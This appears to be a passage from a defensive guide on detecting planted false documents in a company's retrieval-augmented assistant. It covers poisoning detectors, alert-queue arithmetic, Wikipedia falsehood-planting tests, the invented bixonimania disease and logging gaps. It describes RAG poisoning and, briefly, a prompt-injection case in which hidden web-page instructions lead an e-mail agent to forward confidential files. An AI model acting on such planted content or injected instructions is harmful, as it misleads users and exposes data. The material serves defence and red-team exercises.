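TRACE looks for documents that agree too strongly, whereas RAGSentinel looks for documents that disagree with the rest. According to *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, TRACE first measures how much each token in the retrieved documents would influence the model to begin a reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It then takes the five most influential tokens from each document, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. In the balanced setting, a phrase becomes a candidate if it appears in at least four of the five documents.

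TRACE then repeats the measurement with each candidate phrase as the reply. It raises an alert if the same influential words recur in at least three documents. The alert often includes the planted answer, which gives a reviewer a specific claim to check.

In tests where attackers planted five documents per question, this setting detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 8%. For 17 questions with at least three genuine documents supporting the correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39%. A shop that repeats its returns period on a dozen pages could therefore receive many alerts about a correct answer.

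TRACE's developers describe it as a first screening step whose alerts need further checks. It does not determine whether a repeated answer is true, and its tests did not cover attacks that plant a single document. Its thresholds need adjusting when the system retrieves more documents, because answers are then more likely to repeat by chance.

D-SCAN is the last of the five to produce an alert, because it reads the model's attention while the model writes. Attention weights are numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, add up the attention each document receives, divide by its length and convert the results into shares *wₖ* that total 1. They then calculate the entropy, which falls as attention becomes more concentrated:

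*H* = −∑ *wₖ* ln *wₖ*

If five documents each receive 20% of the attention, the entropy is 1.61. If one receives 80% and the others 5% each, it is 0.78. D-SCAN feeds the entropy and several related figures to a simple classifier, which predicts whether the documents include planted text.

Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN on questions that require facts from more than one document. They paired each clean set of five retrieved documents with a copy in which PoisonedRAG texts replaced two of the five. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. D-SCAN's AUC was 0.83 to 0.93 when the model answered each question ten times, and 0.80 to 0.88 when it answered once. D-SCAN also worked when the model resisted the attack and answered correctly, so it could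 reveal a planted document before anyone received the false claim.

In the same experiments, the model assigned higher average probabilities to its own words when the documents were poisoned than when they were clean. This is a reason for operators not to rely on a model's uncertainty as a warning of poisoning.

Ren and colleagues report no false positive rate, so their results can't show how many alerts D-SCAN would produce in practice. Their questions may also make D-SCAN look better than it is. A genuine answer about the newsletter needs only one page, and a model that concentrates on that page could look as if it were under attack. Both D-SCAN and TRACE need access to the inner workings of the answering model, which a company that rents its model through an online service usually doesn't have.

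### Why a balanced test says little about time

D-SCAN's test had as many poisoned cases as clean ones. Balanced tests are common because they measure both missed detections and false alarms efficiently, but planted documents are rare in a real index.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of false chunks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. In a balanced test with 1,000 of each, it raises 950 true alerts and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alerts are correct. Now suppose the shop runs it on an index of one million chunks, of which 20 are false.

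| | Chunks | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Genuine | 999,980 | 1% | About 10,000 |

Only about one alert in 527 is correct. The detector is no worse than before, but genuine chunks now outnumber false ones by about 50,000 to one. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule, where *s* is the share of false chunks caught, *f* the false positive rate and *π* the share of all chunks that are false:

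P(false | alert) = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

According to the TRACE paper, one limitation of the method is that false alerts will outnumber true ones when attacks are rare, unless the false positive rate is extremely low.

A test also starts with the detector's input already in place. In production, GMTP, RAGSentinel, TRACE and D-SCAN don't check a page until a question retrieves it, which takes an average of 3.5 days for a page retrieved twice a week. A balanced test measures none of the three parts of the time to recognition: the wait for the detector to run, the wait for a reviewer and the review itself.

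### Fifty days of alerts

If the shop's staff can review 200 alerts a day, they will need 50 days to get through all 10,019. At two minutes each, 200 reviews take almost seven hours, so this is a full-time job for one person.

If staff read the alerts in random order, they can expect to reach the first false chunk on day 3 and the last on day 48, with an average wait of about 25 days. They will never reach the twentieth, because the detector did not flag it. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every false chunk on sight, but a reviewer who has just dismissed 500 genuine chunks in a row may well dismiss a false one by mistake.

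The find on day 3 could also expose other false chunks from the same account weeks before their turn.

To clear the queue in a day, the shop would need a false positive rate of about 0.018%, or one genuine chunk wrongly flagged in every 5,500. For half the alerts to be correct, the rate would have to be about one in 53,000. CleanBase's average rate of 1.9% would produce 19,000 false alerts on an index of this size, which would take 95 days to review.

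The 50-day queue comes from scanning the whole index at once. Afterwards, the shop may only need to scan new and edited chunks. If 5,000 arrive each day, a 1% false positive rate produces 50 false alerts, which a reviewer can deal with the same day. At 20,000 a day, false alerts alone take up all 200 daily reviews, and above that the queue keeps growing.

The shop should therefore keep new chunks in a separate queue from the backlog. This will help the blue team in an exercise, because every planted document is new. The control team should report that an older false page, still in the backlog, would take much longer to find. CleanBase complicates the separation slightly, since a new document can complete a clique and make the software flag two old ones.

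Detectors that run on every question can create their own queue of alerts. At TRACE's 13% false alarm rate, an assistant that answers 2,000 questions a day would generate about 260 false alerts, 60 more than the staff can review. Many will concern the same pages, so the software should group alerts by document and count them.

### Which alerts to read first

Staff can improve the order of the alerts, for example by starting with the chunks the system retrieves most often, because these can mislead the most people.

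Suppose the 1,000 most-retrieved chunks in the queue include 4 of the 19 false ones, each retrieved ten times a day. The other 15 are each retrieved once a month. As in the earlier examples, 40% of retrievals lead to a false answer, and staff remove a false chunk as soon as they review it.

| | 4 popular false chunks | 15 rare false chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait in random order | 25 days | 25 days |
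| Average wait, most retrieved first | 2.5 days | 28 days |
| False answers in random order | 400 | 5 |
| False answers, most retrieved first | 40 | 6 |

Ranking prevents almost 90% of the false answers and adds only three days to the wait for the rare chunks. The average time to detection for all 19 falls only slightly, from 25 days to 22, so a team that judged the new order by that average alone might conclude that it wasn't worth the trouble.

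Alerts on rarely retrieved documents wait much longer when new alerts keep arriving. If 150 come in each day and all go ahead of the old, rarely retrieved ones, staff have 50 reviews a day left for about 9,000 alerts, which will take them 180 days. If 200 or more come in each day, staff will never reach the old ones. The shop can prevent this by reserving some reviews each day for the oldest alerts. At 40 a day, clearing the old ones would take 225 days, but staff would eventually review every alert.

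Retrieval counts, like exposure, don't measure how serious a claim is, so alerts about safety, money and legal rights should go to the front of the queue whatever their count. A new chunk has no count yet, so ranking by past retrievals would put every newly planted document last. The software can estimate a new chunk's count by running last month's questions against the updated index and recording how often the chunk appears in the results.

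Staff can also rank alerts by the risk of their source. Suppose 100,000 of the million chunks come from web pages and support tickets, and these include 15 of the 20 false chunks. The detector will raise about 14 true alerts and 1,000 false alerts for this group. Staff can review them in five days, and about one in 71 will be correct, compared with one in 527 for the whole index. The other 900,000 chunks will produce about 5 true alerts and 9,000 false ones, which will take another 45 days to review.

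The drawback is that a false page in a trusted source waits longest, and employees may be most likely to believe that page. An intruder with a stolen staff account would benefit from this order. The shop also has to know which sources are risky, and its guess may be wrong. Planting similar documents in each source can show where false text gets in and where reviewers miss it, but not how often real attackers use each source.

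A second detector could shorten the queue before anyone reads it. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 18 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain after requiring both detectors to agree, which is less than a day's work. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, because both may flag the same unusual but genuine page. Other pairs may rarely flag the same document. CleanBase flags documents that resemble one another and RAGSentinel flags those that differ from the rest, so requiring both alerts would probably discard most true ones.

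### Recording alerts in an exercise

The shop's 24 control documents are too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%. The control team can instead run the detector on a random sample of, say, 10,000 existing chunks. Nearly all of them will be genuine, so the share it flags is close to the false positive rate. If it flags 100, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. Before committing to the detector, the shop can multiply that rate by the number of chunks it scans each day to estimate how many false alerts its reviewers would have to check daily.

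For each planted document, the team should record when the detector could first examine it, when it raised an alert, when a reviewer opened the alert, and what the reviewer decided. D-07's alert went unread for four days, and a better detector could not have shortened that delay.

These records matter most for documents that reach their withdrawal date undetected. In a 30-day exercise where alerts wait 50 days for review, the detector may flag a document on the first day and the reviewer may not see it before the exercise ends. Its time to recognition is then censored at 30 days, the same as for a document that produced no alert. The remedy is more reviewers or a better queue order in the first case, and a different detector in the second.

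## How long planted falsehoods survived in open collections

Wikipedia resembles a knowledge base with thousands of reviewers. Volunteers check new edits, and anyone can see who changed a page and when. Since 2004, researchers and critics have planted false statements in it to see how long they last. Editors removed every error within three hours in one test, but half the errors in another were still there after two months. Much of this difference comes from how the testers planted their errors and how long they watched them.

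### Thirteen errors and one account

In August 2004, a writer for the blog Techdirt challenged Al Fasoldt, a journalist who had disparaged Wikipedia, to put a mistake into it and see whether anyone noticed. Fasoldt dismissed the idea, but Alexander Halavais, who taught at the University at Buffalo, tried it. He made 13 changes to 13 pages, ranging from obvious to subtle, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia proves its amazing self-healing powers* (2004). In one, he wrote that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years, and in another, that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing.

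Halavais expected most of the errors to survive and planned to remove them himself after two weeks. Volunteers removed all 13 within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

He had made every change under one invented identity, a visiting lecturer at Oxford. Crawford (2004), in *Wikipedia and Worth*, lists the defences that a member of Wikipedia's technical team described at the time. Volunteers patrol a list of recent changes, contributors keep watchlists of pages that interest them, and an editor who catches one act of vandalism can easily look up every other edit from the same internet address. Finding one error could therefore have exposed all 13.

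Accounts of Halavais's test do not record how many of the 13 errors editors found independently of one another. If they found all 13 independently, the lower 95% confidence bound on their detection rate is 79%. If finding one error led them to the other 12, the test provides only one independent observation, and the bound is 5%.

Another tester got the opposite result soon afterwards. In *Wikipedia != Authoritative?*, Frozen North describes a test in which five errors, inserted over five days, all lasted until the tester removed them. A reader on the same page objected that some had been up for only 20 hours, on articles that few people were likely to have opened. Crawford, apparently referring to this test, calls the changes more subtle than Halavais's. Even if the five errors were independent, the true detection rate over such a short period could have been as high as 45%.

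### Thirty-six fibs about philosophers

The philosopher P.D. Magnus ran a more careful test in November and December 2007 to find out how often Wikipedia editors quickly correct small inaccuracies (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, 2008). He inserted short false statements, which he called fibs, into articles on philosophers and gave editors 48 hours to respond. According to Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, he also tried to make the fibs hard to connect with one another.

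Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists 36 fibs in 35 articles, each with the time it took an editor to respond. Editors removed 15 of the fibs (42%), flagged 3 more, and left 18 alone. This matches Anderson's summary that editors corrected between a third and a half.

Anderson gives a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles. That figure covers only the fibs that somebody noticed. The undetected fibs are censored observations and should be included, which raises the median to about 45 hours, because the eighteenth response came 45 hours and 27 minutes after Magnus inserted the fib. This counts a flag as a detection. If only removals count, the median is more than 48 hours.

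The list also shows editors removing several fibs after catching one. One editor removed the fibs about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green about five hours after Magnus inserted them. Another removed those about Carl Hempel, Michel de Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas after 43 or 44 minutes. That editor's profile described a volunteer who mostly patrolled for vandalism. The Aquinas fib, which said that he encouraged the eating of beans, might have lasted longer if Magnus had planted it alone.

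An editor removed Magnus's fibs about Søren Kierkegaard and John Stuart Mill within minutes and sent warnings to the address he was using. Magnus waited about an hour and a half, then added a second fib to the Mill article. The same editor removed it after two hours and sent a final warning.

These three groups account for 9 of the 36 fibs, which fits Anderson's figure of 20% to 25% for fibs fixed by an editor on vandal patrol. If each group counts as one discovery, the 18 detections fall to 12. Treating the six follow-up finds as early withdrawals instead of detections lowers the estimated share found within 48 hours from 50% to 38%. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often editors would have found a single false statement from an unsuspected account in that time.

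Editors did not always know that what they removed was false. The one who deleted a fib about Martin Heidegger's nickname called it "undue weight to trivial assertion". The one who removed a fib about Michel Foucault's paintings sent a standard message about adding material without a reliable source. In the shop's exercise, the control team would record both as containment without recognition. Such checks are still useful because an editor can ask for a source without knowing the subject.

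Magnus's 48-hour limit also affected the result. An editor flagged his fib about David Hume after 52 hours, but only because a vandal had just filled the same article with obscenities. The editor removed them and noticed the fib two minutes later.

Magnus repeated the test after Wikipedia and its community had changed a good deal. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), Magnus concedes that the original methods were crude but reports "surprisingly similar results". The two tests suggest that the first result was not peculiar to 2007, but they were small and run by the same person, so they can't establish a constant detection rate.

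### Weeks and months

Gregory Kohs, a former Wikipedia editor who had become a critic of the site, tracked his false edits for much longer. In early 2015 he put false statements into about 30 articles. One was that the human body releases rhyolite, a volcanic rock, and that this causes the pain of inflammation. Another was that Ecuadorian students lead hiking tours of the Galapagos Islands in three-piece suits.

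Two accounts of Kohs's Wikipedia experiment seem to disagree. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, quotes Kohs's report that false information in 30 articles lasted for weeks or months in 63% of cases. A *Washington Post* article, republished by IOL as *Hoax lasts 9 years 9 months 3 days*, gives the number of articles as 31 and reports that editors had still not found half the errors after more than two months.

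The percentages measure different things. Kohs counted every error that lasted for weeks, including those an editor eventually caught, while the *Post* counted only those that nobody had caught by the end. About 19 errors lasted for weeks by Kohs's figures, and 15 or 16 were left at the end by the *Post*'s. Both can be right if editors found three or four errors late. Neither account explains why one gives 30 articles and the other 31.

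| Test | False statements | Observed for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halavais, 2004 | 13 | Up to two weeks planned | Editors removed all within three hours |
| Frozen North | 5 | 20 hours to five days | Editors removed none |
| Magnus, 2007 | 36 | 48 hours | Editors removed 15 and flagged 3 |
| Kohs, 2015 | 30 or 31 | More than two months | About half remained |

Magnus and Kohs each found about half of their planted errors still undetected at the end of their tests, although Kohs waited at least 30 times as long. This suggests that editors find most errors in the first two days or not at all, but it does not prove it, because the two men chose different subjects, wrote different kinds of falsehood and worked more than seven years apart.

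Heavy traffic did not expose Kohs's errors. He reported that the articles containing three of them had received more than 125,000 views between them in just over six weeks. Many of those visitors presumably never reached the false sentence, and some who doubted it may have done nothing. Operators should therefore be wary of assuming that users will report a false answer just because thousands have seen it.

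The reviewers' knowledge may matter more. Editors corrected an error about an obscure canal in New York but missed those about Ecuadorian customs, Indian legends and Japanese history. The *Post* blamed the narrow background of Wikipedia's editors, who were mostly young, white, Western men. Four examples are weak evidence. Still, a company could easily have the same problem if the people who check its wiki all work in one department.

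### Twenty-one thousand hoaxes

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoaxes that other people had written and Wikipedia's editors had deleted. Each was a complete article about something that did not exist. The researchers left out false facts in otherwise accurate articles, the kind that Halavais, Magnus and Kohs planted, because Wikipedia has no label for them.

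Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked each new article in a process called patrol. Any volunteer or later reader who suspects a hoax flags the article, and editors discuss whether to delete it. Kumar and colleagues measured the time from patrol to flagging.

| Time since patrol | Share of detected hoaxes flagged by then |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
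| One month | 96% |
| One year | 99% |

Almost all detection happened at the start. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The longer a hoax had lasted, the more likely it was to keep surviving. An average survival time would therefore describe hardly any of these articles. An operator who finds the same pattern should report the share of documents caught at entry separately from the time taken to find the rest.

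The figures look slightly better because timing started only when a patroller reached the article. Patrollers reached 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day, so 1 article in 20 waited more than a day before timing started. For a planted document, the equivalent would be to start timing when a reviewer opens the file.

Patrollers made few false accusations. Editors discussed and cleared 960 flagged articles, about one for every 22 hoaxes they deleted. The hypothetical detector in the previous section did far worse, with only one correct alert in 527, although new articles by strangers probably include many more fabrications than a company's index does.

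Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily page views tended to be found slightly sooner (a rank correlation of −0.23). Hoaxes that lasted longer also collected more views in total, which would not be expected if it took a fixed number of readers to expose a hoax. The median hoax had only 3 views a day, but 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views in total.

The researchers also showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without looking anything up. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust articles that looked well formatted. A classifier scored 86% on the same pairs, but it also used information the readers did not have, such as the author's editing history and how often other articles mentioned the subject. About 25% of the hoaxes that survived for at least a month and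 drew regular readers came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with about 3% of legitimate articles. A company that keeps provenance with each page could give its reviewers similar information.

### The hoaxes nobody has found

Like the security firms' dwell times, these figures cover only falsehoods that somebody found. Kumar and colleagues could not include hoaxes that editors still believed.

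Some long-lived hoaxes were found only by luck. The Signpost's *How many more hoaxes will Wikipedia find?* (2014) describes a falsehood that stayed in an article for more than five years, until the people who had written it as college students confessed. If they had kept quiet, it would have remained there and not been counted in the statistics.

By a rough calculation, this bias most affects the published share of hoaxes that lasted more than a year. If Wikipedia also contained 1,000 undiscovered hoaxes, all more than a year old, the share flagged within an hour would fall only from 90% to 86%, but the share lasting more than a year would rise from 1% to more than 5%. The finding that patrol catches most hoaxes is therefore fairly secure, but the 1% figure could be far too low. Kumar and colleagues ran their classifier over Wikipedia's history and found hoaxes that editors had missed, which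 confirmed that their list was incomplete.

Recent hoaxes distort the sample in a second way. A hoax written a month before the researchers collected their data could enter the sample only if an editor caught it within that month, so the newest hoaxes in the sample look short-lived regardless of the true detection rate.

Planting avoids both problems because the tester has a list of every false statement, including the ones nobody finds. This is the main advantage of the small tests over the large study. Magnus could learn little about rare, long-lived errors from 36 fibs, but he could count all 18 fibs that editors missed.

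Even the end of a hoax can be hard to date. An anonymous Australian invented an Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens, whose article lasted nine years, nine months and three days. During that time, one person corrected its grammar and another noted that it had no sources. In November 2014, an anonymous user marked it as a possible hoax after failing to find the name in several reliable works. An administrator deleted the article the following March. By Kumar and colleagues' measure, the hoax ended when the user flagged it, but readers could still open the page for more than three months afterwards.

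### An invented disease

Unlike Wikipedia's readers, who can see the page they are reading, people who ask a chatbot often see only its answer. The bixonimania case shows how a fabricated source can reach them.

A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition, bixonimania, to test whether AI systems would repeat it as medical fact. Blue light from screens supposedly caused it, making the eyes sore and darkening the skin around them. The researchers left plenty of clues for human readers that the condition was fake. The lead author was listed at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and the acknowledgements included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy, the training school in *Star Trek*.

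*Nature* published the timeline in April 2026. The team published blog posts about bixonimania, an invented condition, in March 2024 and preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) in April and May. Within weeks, chatbots were describing the condition as real. A genuine paper later cited the invented research, and the journal retracted that paper on 30 March 2026, almost two years after the first preprint.

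The first delay, from the preprints' publication to a false answer, was short. The second, from their publication to one public correction, includes the time before the citing paper existed. Neither is a time to detection in the sense used for planted documents, because nobody was responsible for finding the preprints. The retraction corrected only the paper that cited them.

A chatbot could have learned about bixonimania by finding the posts in a web search when a user asked, as a retrieval-augmented system does, or from training data that included them. Developers usually need months to train and release a new model, so answers that appeared within weeks more likely came from a search. Answers given a year or two later could have come from either source.

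An operator can test whether a claim came from training or retrieval by asking the same question with retrieval switched off. If the model still describes the disease, it probably learned the claim in training. If it describes the disease only with retrieval on, the operator should be able to find the document that supplied the claim in the logs. A company can easily run this test on its own assistant, but outsiders testing a commercial chatbot may not be able to switch off its search or see everything it retrieved.

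### What a company can copy

Wikipedia's defences depend partly on software, which a company can reproduce, and partly on a large community, which it usually can't.

| Wikipedia's defence | Equivalent for a company's knowledge base |
|---|---|
| Public list of recent changes | A daily list of new and edited documents, including those that crawlers and synchronisation jobs bring in |
| Watchlists | A notice to the page's owner after every edit |
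| Edit history for each account or address | A search for everything an account has added, provided the index keeps that information |
| Volunteer patrol | A few employees with other duties |
| Readers who can correct a page themselves | Users who see an answer and may have no way to edit its source |

The edit history is probably the most valuable of these, because finding one fabricated page can lead to the same account's other pages, as it did for Magnus's editors. An exercise therefore spreads its documents across accounts. Searching by account helps much less when a crawler added the page, because a single crawler account may have added thousands of unrelated pages.

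A list of changes is useful only if someone reads it. In 2015 the English Wikipedia had 4.8 million pages and about 12,000 veteran editors, or 400 pages per editor, according to IOL. A company with 20,000 documents would need 50 experienced reviewers to match that ratio. Even Wikipedia had a backlog of 5,476 unreviewed pages, and the oldest had waited about 111 days.

German Wikipedia holds new edits in a queue until an experienced editor has reviewed them, but English Wikipedia had not adopted this as its general rule by 2015. A company has no tradition of open editing to protect, so it can keep a new policy out of the index until the page's owner approves it. This would also delay correct updates to the returns policy.

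Obscure subjects need more care because errors in them can be harder to check. Crawford pointed out that readers can find the date the American Civil War ended in any reference book, but may have nowhere to check an obscure technical detail. Crawford was disagreeing with the technician quoted in the same piece, who argued that errors in obscure articles do less harm because fewer people read them. Much of a company's knowledge base is obscure in Crawford's sense. Nobody outside the shop can look up which day its staff newsletter comes out, although an employee with access to the archive can check in seconds.

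The age of a page can also help expose a hoax. Students at George Mason University created a hoax on Wikipedia that went undetected for years. When a later class posted an invented story on the discussion site Reddit, supported by new Wikipedia articles, a reader noticed how recent the articles were and challenged the story after 26 minutes, according to Slashdot's *GMU prof teaches how to falsify Wikipedia and get caught*. An assistant that showed the creation date and author next to each source would let its users make the same check.

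Magnus also wrote about chatbots when he published his repeat test. In *It took me years to write it* (2023), he recalls a talk by Jim Hendler, who said that people came to accept Wikipedia partly because its community changed its practices to address some of their concerns. Magnus observes that something like ChatGPT doesn't have a culture and practices in the same way. A company that runs an assistant has to establish these itself, for example by deciding who reads the list of changes and who answers users' complaints.

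### The cost of planting in public

Some people accused Halavais of vandalism. Crawford declined to take sides, but thought it mattered a good deal that Halavais had always meant to undo his changes. That defence works only if the tester can undo them.

According to the report that Durusau quotes, Kohs had corrected eight of his 30 articles when an administrator blocked his account. Another editor then started putting the falsehoods back, following the principle that editors should reverse anything a blocked user has done, which is meant to protect Wikipedia from vandals. Kohs no longer had an account he could use to remove them again.

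Falsehoods also spread beyond the site where someone planted them, so deleting a Wikipedia hoax does not undo all of its effects. The name Jar'Edo Wens inspired a character in a science fiction book, and at least one nonfiction book listed him as a real god. Kumar and colleagues mention reports that people travelled to Balboa Island in California to study a language that existed only in a hoax article.

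Neither the readers nor the volunteers who cleaned up had agreed to take part in any of these tests. The bixonimania experiment was easier to justify than most because it exposed a real danger in chatbots' medical answers and its preprints contained obvious jokes. However, a patient who asks a chatbot about sore eyes does not see the jokes in the acknowledgements.

There are arguments for public tests. Kohs wanted to challenge the claim that Wikipedia corrects itself, and the site's own statistics could not test this because they left out the errors editors had missed. A private copy would not have had Wikipedia's readers or patrols. Anyone making this argument still has to explain why strangers should bear the risk. A small test with harmless claims and a short time limit, like Magnus's, is much easier to defend than leaving a false medical statement on a popular page for weeks.

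An authorised internal exercise avoids most of these problems. The owner of the knowledge base has consented, the control team knows where every planted document is, and nobody will block the account needed to remove them. The exercise still deceives employees, and the control team has to keep the documents out of any source that outsiders can read. A false page on the shop's public website could end up in someone else's index, and the shop couldn't delete it from there.

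## Monitoring gaps the exercises expose

When a planted document is still undetected on its withdrawal date, the result is a censored detection time, such as "more than 30 days", which doesn't show what needs fixing. To find out, the control team traces the document through the logs and checks which people or software could have caught it at each stage.

### Thirty days with D-09

D-09 is the false page in the shop's register that lists the staff newsletter as coming out on Tuesday instead of Thursday. This timeline of how staff missed it is hypothetical.

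| Time | Hours since indexing | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 5 March, 13:40 | – | The red team saves the page on the shared drive | The drive logs the account |
| 14:02 | 0 | A synchronisation job indexes the page | The index lists the job as the author |
| Friday 6 March, 02:00 | 12 | A nightly check flags a conflict with an older page | An alert in the security queue |
| 09:20 | 19 | An analyst finds no malware or commands and forwards the alert to a shared mailbox | "Not a security issue" |
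| Wednesday 11 March, 10:15 | 140 | The assistant tells an employee that the newsletter comes out on Tuesday | The question and answer, without the retrieved chunks |
| Friday 13 March, 11:05 | 189 | The employee tells the help desk that the day is wrong | A ticket |
| 11:20 | 189 | The help desk closes the ticket | "AI error" |
| Saturday 4 April, 14:02 | 720 | The control team withdraws the page | The register |

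Nobody recognised the page as false, so its detection time is censored at 720 hours, even though an analyst opened an alert about it after 19 hours and someone on the help desk read a complaint about it after 189. A better detector would not have helped, as was also true of D-07, whose alert nobody read.

### Where each chance was lost

For each event, the control team asks whether the system recorded it, whether a rule or a person examined the record, and whether that person had the authority to act.

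| Event | Recorded? | Examined? | Authority to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Partly: the index lost the author's name | No | The newsletter's editor had it, but received no notice |
| Alert | Yes | Yes, by an analyst | No: the analyst could not change newsletter pages |
| False answer | Partly: without the chunks | No | Nobody was responsible for checking answers |
| Complaint | Yes | Yes, by the help desk | No: the help desk could not edit the page and had no instruction to find its owner |

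The first "no" or "partly" in each row is usually the place to start. If the record is incomplete, the shop needs better logging, and having more people read the log won't help much. If the record is complete but nobody reads it, the shop needs a rule or a reviewer. If someone reads it but can't act on it, the shop needs to send it to someone who can.

The team should leave a row out if the event never happened, as when no question retrieved the document.

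### No record of who changed the page

The drive's log recorded the account that saved D-09, but the synchronisation job copied the page into the knowledge base under its own service account. Searching the index by author would therefore not identify the same person's other pages, as is also the case with pages added under a crawler's account.

The index also kept no record of versions. If the newsletter's editor had corrected the page on 12 March, the day before the complaint, the help desk could have opened the page, seen the right day and reasonably concluded that the model had made a mistake. To avoid this, the shop needs to log the document's identifier, a hash of the text, the account that changed the source, the time and the type of change for every write to the index.

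Published guidance covers only part of this. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, an industry guide dated 27 October 2025, lists 12 attributes that operators should log to detect and investigate attacks. They include the time, the identity of the user or machine, the prompt, the answer, the model version, the retrieved documents, and a trace or session identifier that links entries from different systems.

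The Coalition for Secure AI's list of attributes to log has none for a document's version or for its creation, editing or deletion. An operator could log an edit using the time and identity attributes, but the list doesn't include an instruction to do so. The Coalition describes the list as "some of the attributes", so the omission doesn't mean that it considers these records unnecessary. Elsewhere it recommends validating documents and verifying the ingestion pipeline, which could keep a false page out but wouldn't show an investigator who wrote one that got in.

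The Coalition's sample response plans monitor some changes. One tracks updates to an AI agent's memory, and another, called Poison-RAG, covers metadata tags, the labels attached to an item. It addresses an attack in which someone changes the tags on products or articles to move them up or down in a recommender system, leaving their titles and descriptions alone. D-09 has accurate tags and a false sentence, so a tag monitor would probably miss it. The plan's later steps are still useful for a false page, since they remove the item from the index, alert the people who maintain the metadata, have them review it, and rebuild the index.

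Commercial products can have the same gap. The audit log for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office software, records which files it used for each answer. Microsoft documents fields for a file's identifier, address, name, type and sensitivity label, but none for its version, although the log has version fields for the model, plugins and agent. An investigator would therefore have to compare the time of the answer with the file's history, and could still pick the wrong version if the index was out of date at the time.

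### Answers logged without their sources

The shop's answer log recorded the employee's question and the reply but not the chunks behind it. The control team, which knew about D-09 from its register, repeated the question in a replica built from an index snapshot and saw the system retrieve the false page. Defenders in a real incident would have no register and might have no snapshot. Asking the live system again would prove little if the index had changed since.

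In a 2026 post on monitoring AI systems, Microsoft describes an attack that ordinary monitoring can miss. A research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the text to an e-mail agent, which forwards confidential documents to outsiders. No software fails, so the usual measures of speed and errors look normal. That attack at least leaves unusual e-mails as evidence, whereas D-09 produced only one short, fluent answer to an ordinary question.

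Microsoft recommends logging where retrieved content came from, partly because this helps a security team tell a model's mistake from an attack through content the system trusted. If the retrieved chunks had been logged, the help desk could have told the two apart in two minutes. The page would need checking if any chunk contained Tuesday, but if every chunk contained Thursday, the model had misread them.

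The log should identify chunks as well as documents, because a long page may contain one false paragraph. It should also record which retrieved chunks reached the prompt. The Coalition's attribute for retrieved documents does not specify either detail.

The shop can test its records without planting a fabricated document. Someone picks ten answers from the previous week and asks a colleague to find, for each one, the exact text the model read, the account that wrote it and the time of the last change. If the colleague fails on most of them, the shop knows it could not investigate a false answer. Microsoft suggests that an AI system may not be ready for production if its operator can't reconstruct what an agent did.

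### Alerts that nobody owns

The analyst who opened the alert about D-09 was not careless. The page contained no malware or commands. The analyst didn't know which day the newsletter came out, and the newsletter's editor, who did, never saw the alert. The mailbox belonged to a department, so everyone in it could assume that somebody else was reading it.

This gap is likely wherever one team runs the detectors and other people write the documents. The Coalition's example table of responsibilities has columns for an incident commander, an AI engineer, legal staff and communications staff, but none for the content owner. The Coalition does tell readers to adapt the table, and it includes "business stakeholders" in the response team. Its Poison-RAG plan is better here because the alert goes to the people who maintain the tags.

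The shop could name an owner for every source and, where possible, every page. The software would send alerts about factual conflicts to that owner, with a copy to security, and then to the owner's manager if nobody answered within two working days. Security should keep handling alerts about hidden commands or strange accounts. For a crawled web page, which has no owner inside the company, the shop can name whoever requested the crawl.

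Owners also need the power to act. If the newsletter's editor can correct the page on the drive but can't stop the assistant from using the old copy, users may keep getting the wrong answer even after the editor has correctly diagnosed the problem. Someone must be able to suspend a page from retrieval at once, and the owner must know who that is.

Security rules based on user activity or injected commands will rarely produce an alert for a false page. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for investigating activity in Copilot and its Azure AI services. Investigators following it first establish who used the system and when, then which resources the system accessed, and only then assess any alerts. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that under the playbook, more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour are worth checking. One employee asking about a newsletter would generate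 far fewer. Copilot's audit log also flags files in which the software has detected an injected command, but D-09 contains no such command.

### Complaints filed as model errors

Language models are known to make mistakes, so "AI error" is an easy label for a wrong answer. Applying it also ends the investigation, because a help desk can't repair a model. The label may be right most of the time, which makes wrong answers with other causes harder to notice.

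In a 2026 post on incident response, Microsoft warns that many organisations have not set up their AI systems to produce warning signals, so defenders may first hear of an incident from customer complaints or social media. It adds that if a company's incident categories leave out the harms AI can cause, staff will file them under "other" and lose the signal. Microsoft's examples mostly involve harmful content, such as dangerous instructions. A fabricated document fits an existing security category, data integrity, but the help desk sees only the wrong answer it caused.

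The Coalition's categories would not help much either. They define data poisoning as the contamination of training data, which doesn't describe D-09. The entry for data integrity violations is closer because it covers tampering with a system's inputs. The shop's help desk needs a plainer label, such as "answer matches a wrong page", and a button in the assistant that attaches the trace identifier to the complaint.

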